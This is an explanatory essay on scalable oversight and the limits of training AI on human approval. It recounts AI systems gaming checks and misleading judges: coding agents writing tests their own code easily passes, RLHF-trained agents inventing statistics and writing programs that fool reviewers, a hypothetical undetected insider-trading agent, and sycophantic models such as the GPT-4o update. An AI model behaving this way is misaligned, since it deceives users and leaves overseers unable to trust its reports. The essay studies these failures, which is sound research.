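# Getting capable AI agents to do what humans want when humans cannot easily tell what that is

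## The goal, and why training on human approval does not reach it

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not evaluate unaided. Developers train AI systems partly by having people mark their output as better or worse, which depends on those people being able to tell which output is better. People can usually judge a short email, but they often can't judge a contract of several thousand pages or a change to a large program, and they may approve work they would reject if they knew what was in it.

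In 2022, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described the goal of its Scalable Alignment Team as getting very capable agents to do what people want "even when it is difficult for humans to know what that is". In this literature, an agent is any AI system that carries out a task, such as answering a question or operating a computer. The goal covered subtle biases, factual errors and deception that people would normally miss, either because they reason badly or because the agent is too capable for them to follow.

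Reviewers can approve biased, incorrect or deceptive work because they don't see what is wrong with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) mentions loan-screening systems that turned down applicants from minority groups at disproportionate rates. If each refusal came with an ordinary reason, such as a short credit history, a reviewer who read one file at a time would find nothing to object to, because the pattern only shows across thousands of files. Similarly, a summary of a long annual report might give last year's debt as this year's, and anyone who read only the summary would approve it. As an example of deception, the paper describes a coding agent whose developers reward it for every change that goes into use. The agent learns to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look, and to write tests that its own code will easily pass.

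The Alignment Team, a sister team at DeepMind, studied a different problem, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. The two problems overlap, and the coding agent may well be an example of both. But an agent that misreads a table and reports the wrong figure isn't knowingly defying anyone, and the Scalable Alignment goal still fails if the judge misses the error. An agent that openly refuses an instruction does knowingly act against its designers, but people can easily notice it.

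It is hard to say when a machine does something "knowingly". Shah and colleagues (2025) call behaviour misaligned when it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. They contrast this with a mistake, such as when an agent overloads a power line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The definition is deliberately broad, and it counts the loan model as misaligned even if nothing in that model resembles a plan to deceive.

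The term "scalable oversight" is older than the team's goal and originally had a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot's user cares about something like how happy she would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. People had a good way to evaluate the work but could use it only occasionally. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly describes training an agent "with sparse human feedback". By the time of the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the term also covered systems that surpass human expertise. With those systems, more hours of inspection may not help, because the judge may not be able to evaluate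 the work at all.

### Training on approval

Shah and Irving started from what they considered the default way to build an agent. Developers pretrain a model on a task such as predicting internet text, then fine-tune it to do useful work, using human judgements to measure how useful the work is.

Pretraining produces a model that can reproduce many facts but answers questions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

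Much of that difference comes from fine-tuning, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first show the model good answers to questions, so that it learns to reply instead of continuing the text. Then they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This person is the judge, whose verdict developers use to evaluate or train the agent. People can't read every answer that training generates, so a separate model, called the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict what the judge would prefer. It gives each answer a number, called the reward. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the agent so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

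The usual way to fit the reward model assumes that the judge's choices follow a simple formula. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The formula predicts that the judge is equally likely to pick either answer when their rewards are equal, and picks A about 73% of the time when A's reward is one point higher. Training sets the rewards so that these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't include whether A is true, so if judges tend to prefer a certain kind of false answer, a perfectly fitted reward model will give that kind of answer a high reward.

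Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now replace many of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as a response to this bottleneck. In RLAIF, an AI model makes some or all of the comparisons, often using a written list of principles. This saves labour but does not solve the underlying problem, because a model can misjudge too. If the principles are flawed, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), RLAIF will pass the flaws on to the trained model "consistently and efficiently". Developers also use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of training today, with most of its influence on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.

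Any reward leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, without doing the task better. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision. If its developers reward it for using bleach because clean offices tend to use a lot, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a fair measure of cleaning until the robot began to optimise it, which is an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law. When the reward is a judge's approval, an agent can earn it by exploiting the judge's errors.

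### A judge who is right most of the time

An invented example shows how much damage a small error can do. An agent writes 1,000 answers, and 600 of them are right. The judge approves 90% of the right answers (540) and 40% of the wrong ones (160). Of the 700 approved answers, 77% are right, compared with 60% of all the answers. Approval is therefore evidence that an answer is right, and training on it looks sensible.

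Now suppose the agent finds a style of wrong answer that the judge approves 95% of the time, perhaps a confident answer with a precise figure that nobody looks up. The judge approves right answers 90% of the time, so the agent gets more approval for wrong answers in this style than for right ones.

The style can be very rare at the start. Say that it accounts for 10 of the 400 wrong answers and that the judge's overall figures stay as above. The judge still gives the correct verdict on 780 answers in 1,000, and an audit of her average accuracy would show nothing unusual. What training then does depends on how hard it pushes. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the model they started with, and the weight on that penalty, λ, sets how far the agent can move. If approval counts as a reward of 1 and disapproval as 0, the ideal result of such training has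 a known form: the new share of each kind of answer is proportional to its old share times e^(approval rate / λ). For this example that gives:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers in the style | Approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 70% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 0.1) | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.01) | 29% | 71% | 94% |

Moderate training on this judge's approval greatly improves the agent's answers, but further training makes them much worse, even as approval keeps rising. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and considers it unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is a learned approximation of what people want. Developers can limit it by keeping the penalty strong or stopping early. To know when to stop, though, they need to measure how often the agent is right. That requires ground truth, meaning correct answers that are known to whoever runs the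 test but not to the judge. On work that nobody can check, developers can measure only approval.

A more accurate judge may not help either. Suppose the judge learns to catch more ordinary wrong answers, so that only 20% of them get past her. Her accuracy rises from 78% to about 85%, but the style still gets more approval than the truth. For an agent under strong pressure to win approval, the judge's worst exploitable error matters more than her average accuracy.

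The table rests on the optimistic assumption that the agent could produce right answers nearly every time if training favoured them. An agent that can do no better than 60% gets approval for an honest attempt only 70% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4), so it would gain approval by adopting any style that passes more often. If the questions are so hard that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, that figure falls to 50%. Judges are also likely to be weakest on hard questions.

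This is only arithmetic. Whether real training produces such styles, and how quickly, is an empirical question, and it has since happened in experiments.

### Failures that better scores would hide

Shah and Irving listed three ways the default recipe could go wrong, and the example covers only the first, unreliable judges. People miss subtle errors, reason with biases, or lack the context the task requires. For example, Shah and colleagues point out that reward models tend to favour long answers, and offer two explanations. The reward model may have learned to favour length because people preferred informative answers that happened to be long. Or the judges themselves may favour long answers, especially when they are tired or find the content hard to evaluate. More and better-chosen comparisons can correct the first problem, but a bias in the judges will also affect the new comparisons.

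The agent's reasoning may also be hidden. Shah and Irving wanted to know why a system acts as well as what it does, partly because its reasons might be objectionable in themselves and partly because they expected good reasoning to hold up better in new situations. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it when someone catches it trading on inside information. A judge who looks at the returns can't distinguish a good analyst from an undetected fraud, so training rewards both. Training may even select for a system that represents its own conduct as legitimate, which would make questioning it less useful.

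A third worry is that an agent that reaches correct answers by sound reasoning in training may still behave differently elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues discuss this as distributional shift, giving the example of a cleaning robot whose habits from offices could be dangerous on a factory floor. With more capable agents, the problem may be the goal the agent has learned. In Shah and colleagues' story of the coding agent, "write good code" and "get changes into use" would earn much the same reward as long as reviewers examine everything. As the developers grow confident, they give the agent more permissions and watch it less, and the two goals then lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Even a flawless judge would not rule it out, because a judge can only assess behaviour that occurs in training.

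### Why the plan had three parts

The response that Shah and Irving proposed, which they presented as part of a plan, had a component for each failure.

Judges were to get help from other people, such as peers, specialists and the wider public, and from the agents. The agents would explain their behaviour, cite evidence and argue against themselves when they were wrong. In debate, one proposal of this kind, two models argue against each other in front of the judge. In the example above, if help lowers approval of the bad style from 95% to 85% while approval of right answers stays at 90%, right answers again win the most approval. Help that makes the judge suspicious of everything could lower both figures equally, leaving the bad style ahead.

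The next component was to make an agent's explanations match the reasoning that produced its behaviour. Developers might get the agent to reason in text, or use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to find out what it has represented. The remaining component was red teaming, a search for inputs that make the agent fail in ways that ordinary use would not reveal.

Shah and Irving thought that none of these would be enough alone. If the judge has help but no guarantee that explanations are faithful, the agent can settle on an answer for one reason and then make a plausible case for it on other grounds, which is what the judge evaluates. Faithful explanations can be too long for a judge to check without help. A full record of an agent's reasoning might fill terabytes, and reading a single terabyte of English text at 250 words a minute would take more than a thousand years.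 The record could be exponentially larger if the agent relies on compact rules of thumb that take enormous space to spell out for a human reader.

Even together, those two components still miss rare failures. If an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, a judge who examines 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing it, however good her assistance. Someone has to search for such failures deliberately and be able to recognise them. Red teamers who relied on the unaided judge from the example would record 95% of the answers in the bad style as successes. Shah and Irving therefore made red teaming depend on the other two components, which define failure.

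The argument explains why each of the three parts needs the others, but it doesn't show that together they are enough. The parts also aren't independent safeguards. If the help misleads the judge about some kind of answer, the red team will repeat her mistake and overlook the failures she would approve.

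## What counts as "what humans want" when people do not know it

Help misleads a judge when it moves her verdict away from the right one. If she is checking last year's debt in an annual report, the facts determine the right verdict. The right verdict is less clear when the question is what she wants, and DeepMind's statement of the goal doesn't settle it. "What humans want" can mean at least four things, and an agent could satisfy one while failing the others.

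Suppose an amateur cellist has a slow-growing tumour in her forearm and can have either an operation or radiotherapy. She tells an AI agent to book whichever treatment can start first. The hospital can operate on Tuesday but can't begin radiotherapy until Thursday, so following her instruction means booking the operation.

But if the agent asks her to choose between the two, she picks radiotherapy, because she would rather avoid surgery and assumes that both treatments work equally well. RLHF collects present verdicts like this one.

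Her assumption is wrong. Of every 100 patients like her, 15 die of the tumour within ten years of radiotherapy, compared with 5 after the operation. When she hears this, she switches to the operation. Then she learns that the operation damages a nerve in 30 of every 100 patients, who can never play again, while radiotherapy leaves the hand unharmed, so she switches back to radiotherapy. If there is nothing else relevant to learn, that is her informed verdict. The death rates alone had led her to choose the operation, so true but incomplete information can move a judge away from her informed verdict.

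Long reflection could change her mind again. Suppose she remembers urging her brother, a keen runner, to have an operation that put his knee at risk for a similar gain in survival. That advice doesn't fit well with her own choice, though remembering it gives her no new facts about her treatments. After some months of reflection, she decides that her advice was right and that she should follow it herself, so she now wants the operation.

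### Asking people instead of writing rules

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell gave reasons for aiming beyond people's current judgments. They first considered how an AI system could learn what people want. They thought human values were too complex for developers to write down as rules. A rule that mentions gender, for instance, only works if the system can recognise gender, and they cited a finding that commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. People may also know which of two outcomes is better without being able to state the rule behind their choice, and values vary across cultures, legal systems and situations. Irving and Askell therefore proposed asking people many questions about particular cases and training a model on the answers.

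People's direct answers about what they want are likely to be unreliable for several reasons. Quick answers can reflect biases, such as favouring one's own group. People may also lack specialised knowledge; deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more computation than a person can manage. The right answer can also depend on local practice. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Communities may differ on whether the second player should return at least half.

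Irving and Askell believed that a right answer still exists in these cases. They imagined pointing out people's biases to them, giving them all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Alignment could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". This combines the cellist's informed verdict with her verdict after reflection. Nobody can carry out this procedure, but some questions may come closer to it than others. For example, researchers can ask whether someone prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, rather than just which she prefers.

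Irving and Askell identified this ideal with reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't upset and doesn't stand to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can revise either, and she reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree. In the narrow version, she only smooths out irregularities in what she already thought. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may end up with a very different view.

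The cellist's advice to her brother suggests the principle that a gain of ten percentage points in survival is worth risking a favourite pastime. Her choice of radiotherapy conflicts with it. She can reach equilibrium by choosing the operation, or by rejecting the principle, keeping radiotherapy and concluding that she advised her brother badly.

Irving and Askell weren't sure that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they quoted the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a human as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. They argued that a method like debate doesn't depend on this ideal, because a conversation meant to convince a judge makes sense even if she relies on intuition and emotion. That is a good reason to think debate can be run with real people, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdict after a debate is what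 she wants in any deeper sense than her verdict before it.

### Missing facts and unsettled wants

When the cellist assumed that the treatments worked equally well, she was missing a fact that her doctors knew. A helper can correct her by telling her the death rates, and anyone who knows the rates can check whether the help worked. The factual errors in DeepMind's goal are of this kind. Biases often mix questions of fact with value judgments. Whether a loan model refuses one group more often is a question of fact, but people can agree on the figures and still disagree about how large a difference is unfair.

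Now suppose that she knows everything about both treatments and still can't say which she wants. She has to weigh 10 extra deaths in 100 patients against 30 in 100 who can no longer play, and no medical study can measure how much playing is worth to her. If a new trial showed that the figure for nerve damage was between 28 and 32, she would be as torn as before. A very different figure, such as 1 in 100, might settle the matter, but only because it would make the choice easy. As things stand, her doctors don't have a ground truth that she lacks.

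This limits what experiments on assisted judgement can show. Irving and Askell recommended starting with questions with known answers, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the help worked. Good results on such questions are evidence that help can supply missing facts, but much weaker evidence that it works when people have not settled what they want.

Experimenters can partly get around not knowing the right answer by measuring bias instead. Irving and Askell described a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with around 5,000 CVs, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding ones. The names significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, so an experimenter could test whether arguments reduce its influence.

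### Which want should guide an agent

An agent that could work out all of the cellist's verdicts would still need to know which to follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared six possible targets: instructions, intentions, the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, informed preferences, interests and values. An agent can follow instructions too literally, as happened when King Midas got his wish and everything he touched turned to gold. Following intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend something harmful or base an intention on a mistake. Behaviour is also a poor guide, because people act on addictions and sometimes want to hurt others, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. Developers nevertheless rely heavily on evidence from behaviour, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*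 (2024), which notes that someone can click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

Informed preferences remove errors of fact and reasoning. Gabriel objected that a well-informed person who reasons perfectly can still want to harm herself or someone else. Serving her interests instead would prevent some of that harm, but stealing might be in her interest, and that wouldn't entitle her to do it. He therefore favoured principles that let people direct an agent within limits that protect others. On this view, none of the cellist's four verdicts would justify an action by itself, although her choice harms nobody else and reasonable principles would probably leave it to her.

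Values are harder to measure than preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people which criteria they used in past choices.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, objected more fundamentally to preferences as a target for alignment. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a system that learns the ranking without the reasons is unlikely to extend it to new situations in ways those people would endorse. Someone who knows only that the cellist chose radiotherapy can't tell whether she would choose it for a tumour in her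 leg.

They also argued that people sometimes have no complete ranking to learn. A person has a preferential gap between two options when she prefers neither and doesn't consider them equally good. Suppose the hospital offers the cellist a version of the operation with one day less on the ward. If she had considered the operation and radiotherapy equally good, she would now choose the operation with the shorter stay. If she is still torn, she has a preferential gap. A reward model can't represent this because it gives each option a single number. Both versions of the operation would need the same reward as radiotherapy, but the version with the shorter stay would need a higher reward than the other.

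Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial answer, because people's values can change without their learning anything. Someone who takes up a new way of life may come to care about different things, and her new preferences needn't be better informed than her old ones. They propose instead training general-purpose assistants to meet a shared standard of good assistance. A good assistant would explain the cellist's options, admit that it doesn't know which is better for her and leave the decision to her. They note that RLHF already works partly this way, since developers ask judges whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it.

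This seems a better description of what judges do, and it fits the cellist's case well. But a judge still has to decide whether the assistant met the standard. If she can't tell whether it explained the risks fairly, she needs help with that question instead.

### When reflection and judges disagree

Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria and that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reached. The cellist may adopt the principle and stick to it if she thinks about her brother before she hears about nerve damage, but she may be more inclined to reject it if she has already spent months defending radiotherapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of moral questions affected professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced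 the effect.

Defenders of the method reply that wide reflection can take such findings into account, so a person who knows about order effects can try to correct for them, for example by going through the arguments in both orders. But if the two orders lead her to different verdicts, she can't use psychology to decide which to keep. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith lists this kind of indeterminacy among his reasons for doubting that an idealised version of a person can provide an authoritative standard for what she should value.

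Disagreement between people raises a similar problem. Some of it comes from missing facts, and sharing them should reduce it. Where it comes from values, pooling the judges' verdicts may not produce a coherent answer. Suppose three members of a hospital panel rank an operation, radiotherapy and waiting:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Operation | Radiotherapy | Waiting |
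| Member B | Radiotherapy | Waiting | Operation |
| Member C | Waiting | Operation | Radiotherapy |

Two of the three prefer the operation to radiotherapy, two prefer radiotherapy to waiting, and two prefer waiting to the operation. Whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. A reward model fitted to their comparisons would give all three options the same reward, just as it would if the panel were indifferent.

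Majorities can also be wrong in ways that more votes won't correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described a case in which most labellers fail to notice antisemitic tropes, and suggested giving more weight to the people such material harms, partly because they tend to know more about its effects. Gabriel thought it more promising to look for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, such as those they would choose without knowing their own place in society.

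Irving and Askell suggested that when people disagree about the answer to a question, an AI system can usually do nothing or ask them to deliberate further. They acknowledged that this does not work in emergencies, such as when a car's brakes fail. It also works poorly for the cellist, because her tumour keeps growing while she deliberates.

### Help that forms a want

If the cellist has no settled want before her helper starts talking, what the helper mentions first may partly determine what she ends up wanting. The helper can influence her this way without saying anything false, and formal work on debate has shown that the framing of true evidence can steer a judge. Training the helper on her approval makes this more worrying, because it can favour an agent that leads her to want whatever is easiest to provide. Forming a want isn't always wrong, since people deliberately learn to appreciate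 music they once disliked. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought it far from obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

An experiment could at least show whether a helper is shaping what patients want or only informing it. Researchers would randomly divide 400 patients with the cellist's condition into two groups and give both the same facts, but the helper would begin with survival for one group and with the risk to the hand for the other. Suppose 70% of the first group and 40% of the second chose the operation. The researchers would then test everyone's knowledge of the figures and correct any mistakes. If the gap closed, the order had mainly affected what patients understood. If it remained, the order had affected how patients weighed facts that both groups knew.

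Finding no gap would prove less, because two helpers with the same slant could push both groups in the same direction. Researchers could check for a shared slant by asking patients beforehand how many extra deaths in 100 they would accept to avoid a 30% risk of never playing again. If the cellist said five and later chose radiotherapy, which leads to ten, then she had changed how she weighed the risks as well as learned more about them. Researchers could not make this comparison for a patient who had no answer beforehand.

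## Models that learn to win approval for wrong answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure whether training on approval makes an agent more accurate or only more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this for reading comprehension and programming. After RLHF, the agents won more approval but were hardly more accurate, and judges accepted many more of their wrong answers. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in the experiment, mostly in the reading comprehension part.

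### More approval, same accuracy

In the reading task, the agent chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Several people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the agent wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

Wen and colleagues trained one reading agent with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For another, they fitted the reward model to people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model for programming. Instead, they observed that judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, and rewarded the agent for passing the two easiest tests for each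 problem. This crude reward agreed with the judges' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (0.63).

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 reading judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The 10 programming judges, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests.

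| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the second row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

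The judges' written comments help explain why. The reading agent invented evidence even before RLHF, but judges often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the invented evidence fit its answers better. In one case the agent backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The agent also quoted real passages selectively, and it was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other.

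The programming agent learned to pass the kind of tests that judges write. On one problem, the program it wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the judge tried. The program it wrote after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote. Its programs after RLHF were also harder to read, with more tangled logic, and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

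Wen and colleagues call this "unintended" sophistry because they did not tell the agent to mislead anyone, train it on examples of deception or design a reward to encourage deception. Earlier researchers had often built misleading models on purpose to study them. This difference may matter for detection. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had identified flawed programs from one deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the agent trained with RLHF. Perhaps the second probe failed because this agent had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

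The researchers also trained agents with ground truth as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### What the reading agent could see

The reward for the reading agent was more flawed than the paper made clear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the agent's argument. Without the passage, it could not check whether the argument was true. The agent did receive the passage, but the code cut it off so early that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question. In those cases the agent mostly had to guess,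 and training could do little more than make its guesses sound better.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer model that could read it and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

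Wen's team told critics that they had limited the information on purpose, since people who check an agent's work can't read everything either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model, which stood in for a hurried judge, but a weaker one of cutting the agent's own text, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid. The reading results probably show what happens when neither the agent nor its reward model has access to the truth. This can happen on very hard questions, but it isn't the ordinary RLHF that the team claimed to study.

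The programming result holds up better, because it is easy to see why an agent rewarded for passing two easy tests would learn to pass easy tests. But the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The evidence is also thin, since the study used only ten judges and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often judges would accept the repaired reading agent's remaining mistakes.

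*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some separate evidence. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is probably an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, according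 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

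OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It released the update based on the good results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

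The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. If users like being flattered, a model that flatters them more will do well in both training and the trial.

Reading individual answers might not have exposed the problem either. If a user plans to leave a steady job and sell pottery, encouragement and caution can both be reasonable answers. Suppose the old model encouraged 50 in every 100 plans like this and the new one encourages 60. A tester who reads 20 answers from each would expect 10 encouraging answers from the old model and 12 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. She would need nearly 400 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and she would have to know to count encouragement. Some of the GPT-4o update's faults were less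 subtle, though, since OpenAI saw that something was wrong after only two days of monitoring the release.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers had described this behaviour well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used "sycophancy" to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

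To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used for RLHF. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

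A six-point preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good disagreeable one 56% of the time. By the formula for fitting reward models, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. If 10% of the agent's answers were agreeable before training, about 55% would be afterwards. Real training rewards many features at once, and their effects can conflict. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

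Measurements from 2026 make preference data look like a less important cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three datasets, including Anthropic's. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the difference varied between datasets and was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at successive stages of training. Sycophancy was already well established after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Training on preferences often added little or none.

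Human approval could still be an indirect cause. Developers often take their example answers from existing models, and if judges' preferences shaped those models, the new model could learn to flatter from the examples. But these results suggest that better judges at the preference stage would remove only part of the problem, because developers would also have to change the examples.

### AI persuaders against champion debaters

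The systems in these studies were mostly old or small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models can change people's minds when told to. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among participants who had chatted to an AI system about a non-political topic.

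The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

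Volume seems to explain much of the advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar speeds and lengths, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

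The experiments don't show that AI can make people believe falsehoods as easily as truths. The policy proposals had no ground truth, so someone who changed her mind may have moved towards the verdict she would reach if fully informed. Each persuader argued an assigned side with nobody arguing the other, and the experiments never compared arguments for right and wrong answers to the same question. Some models also made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones.

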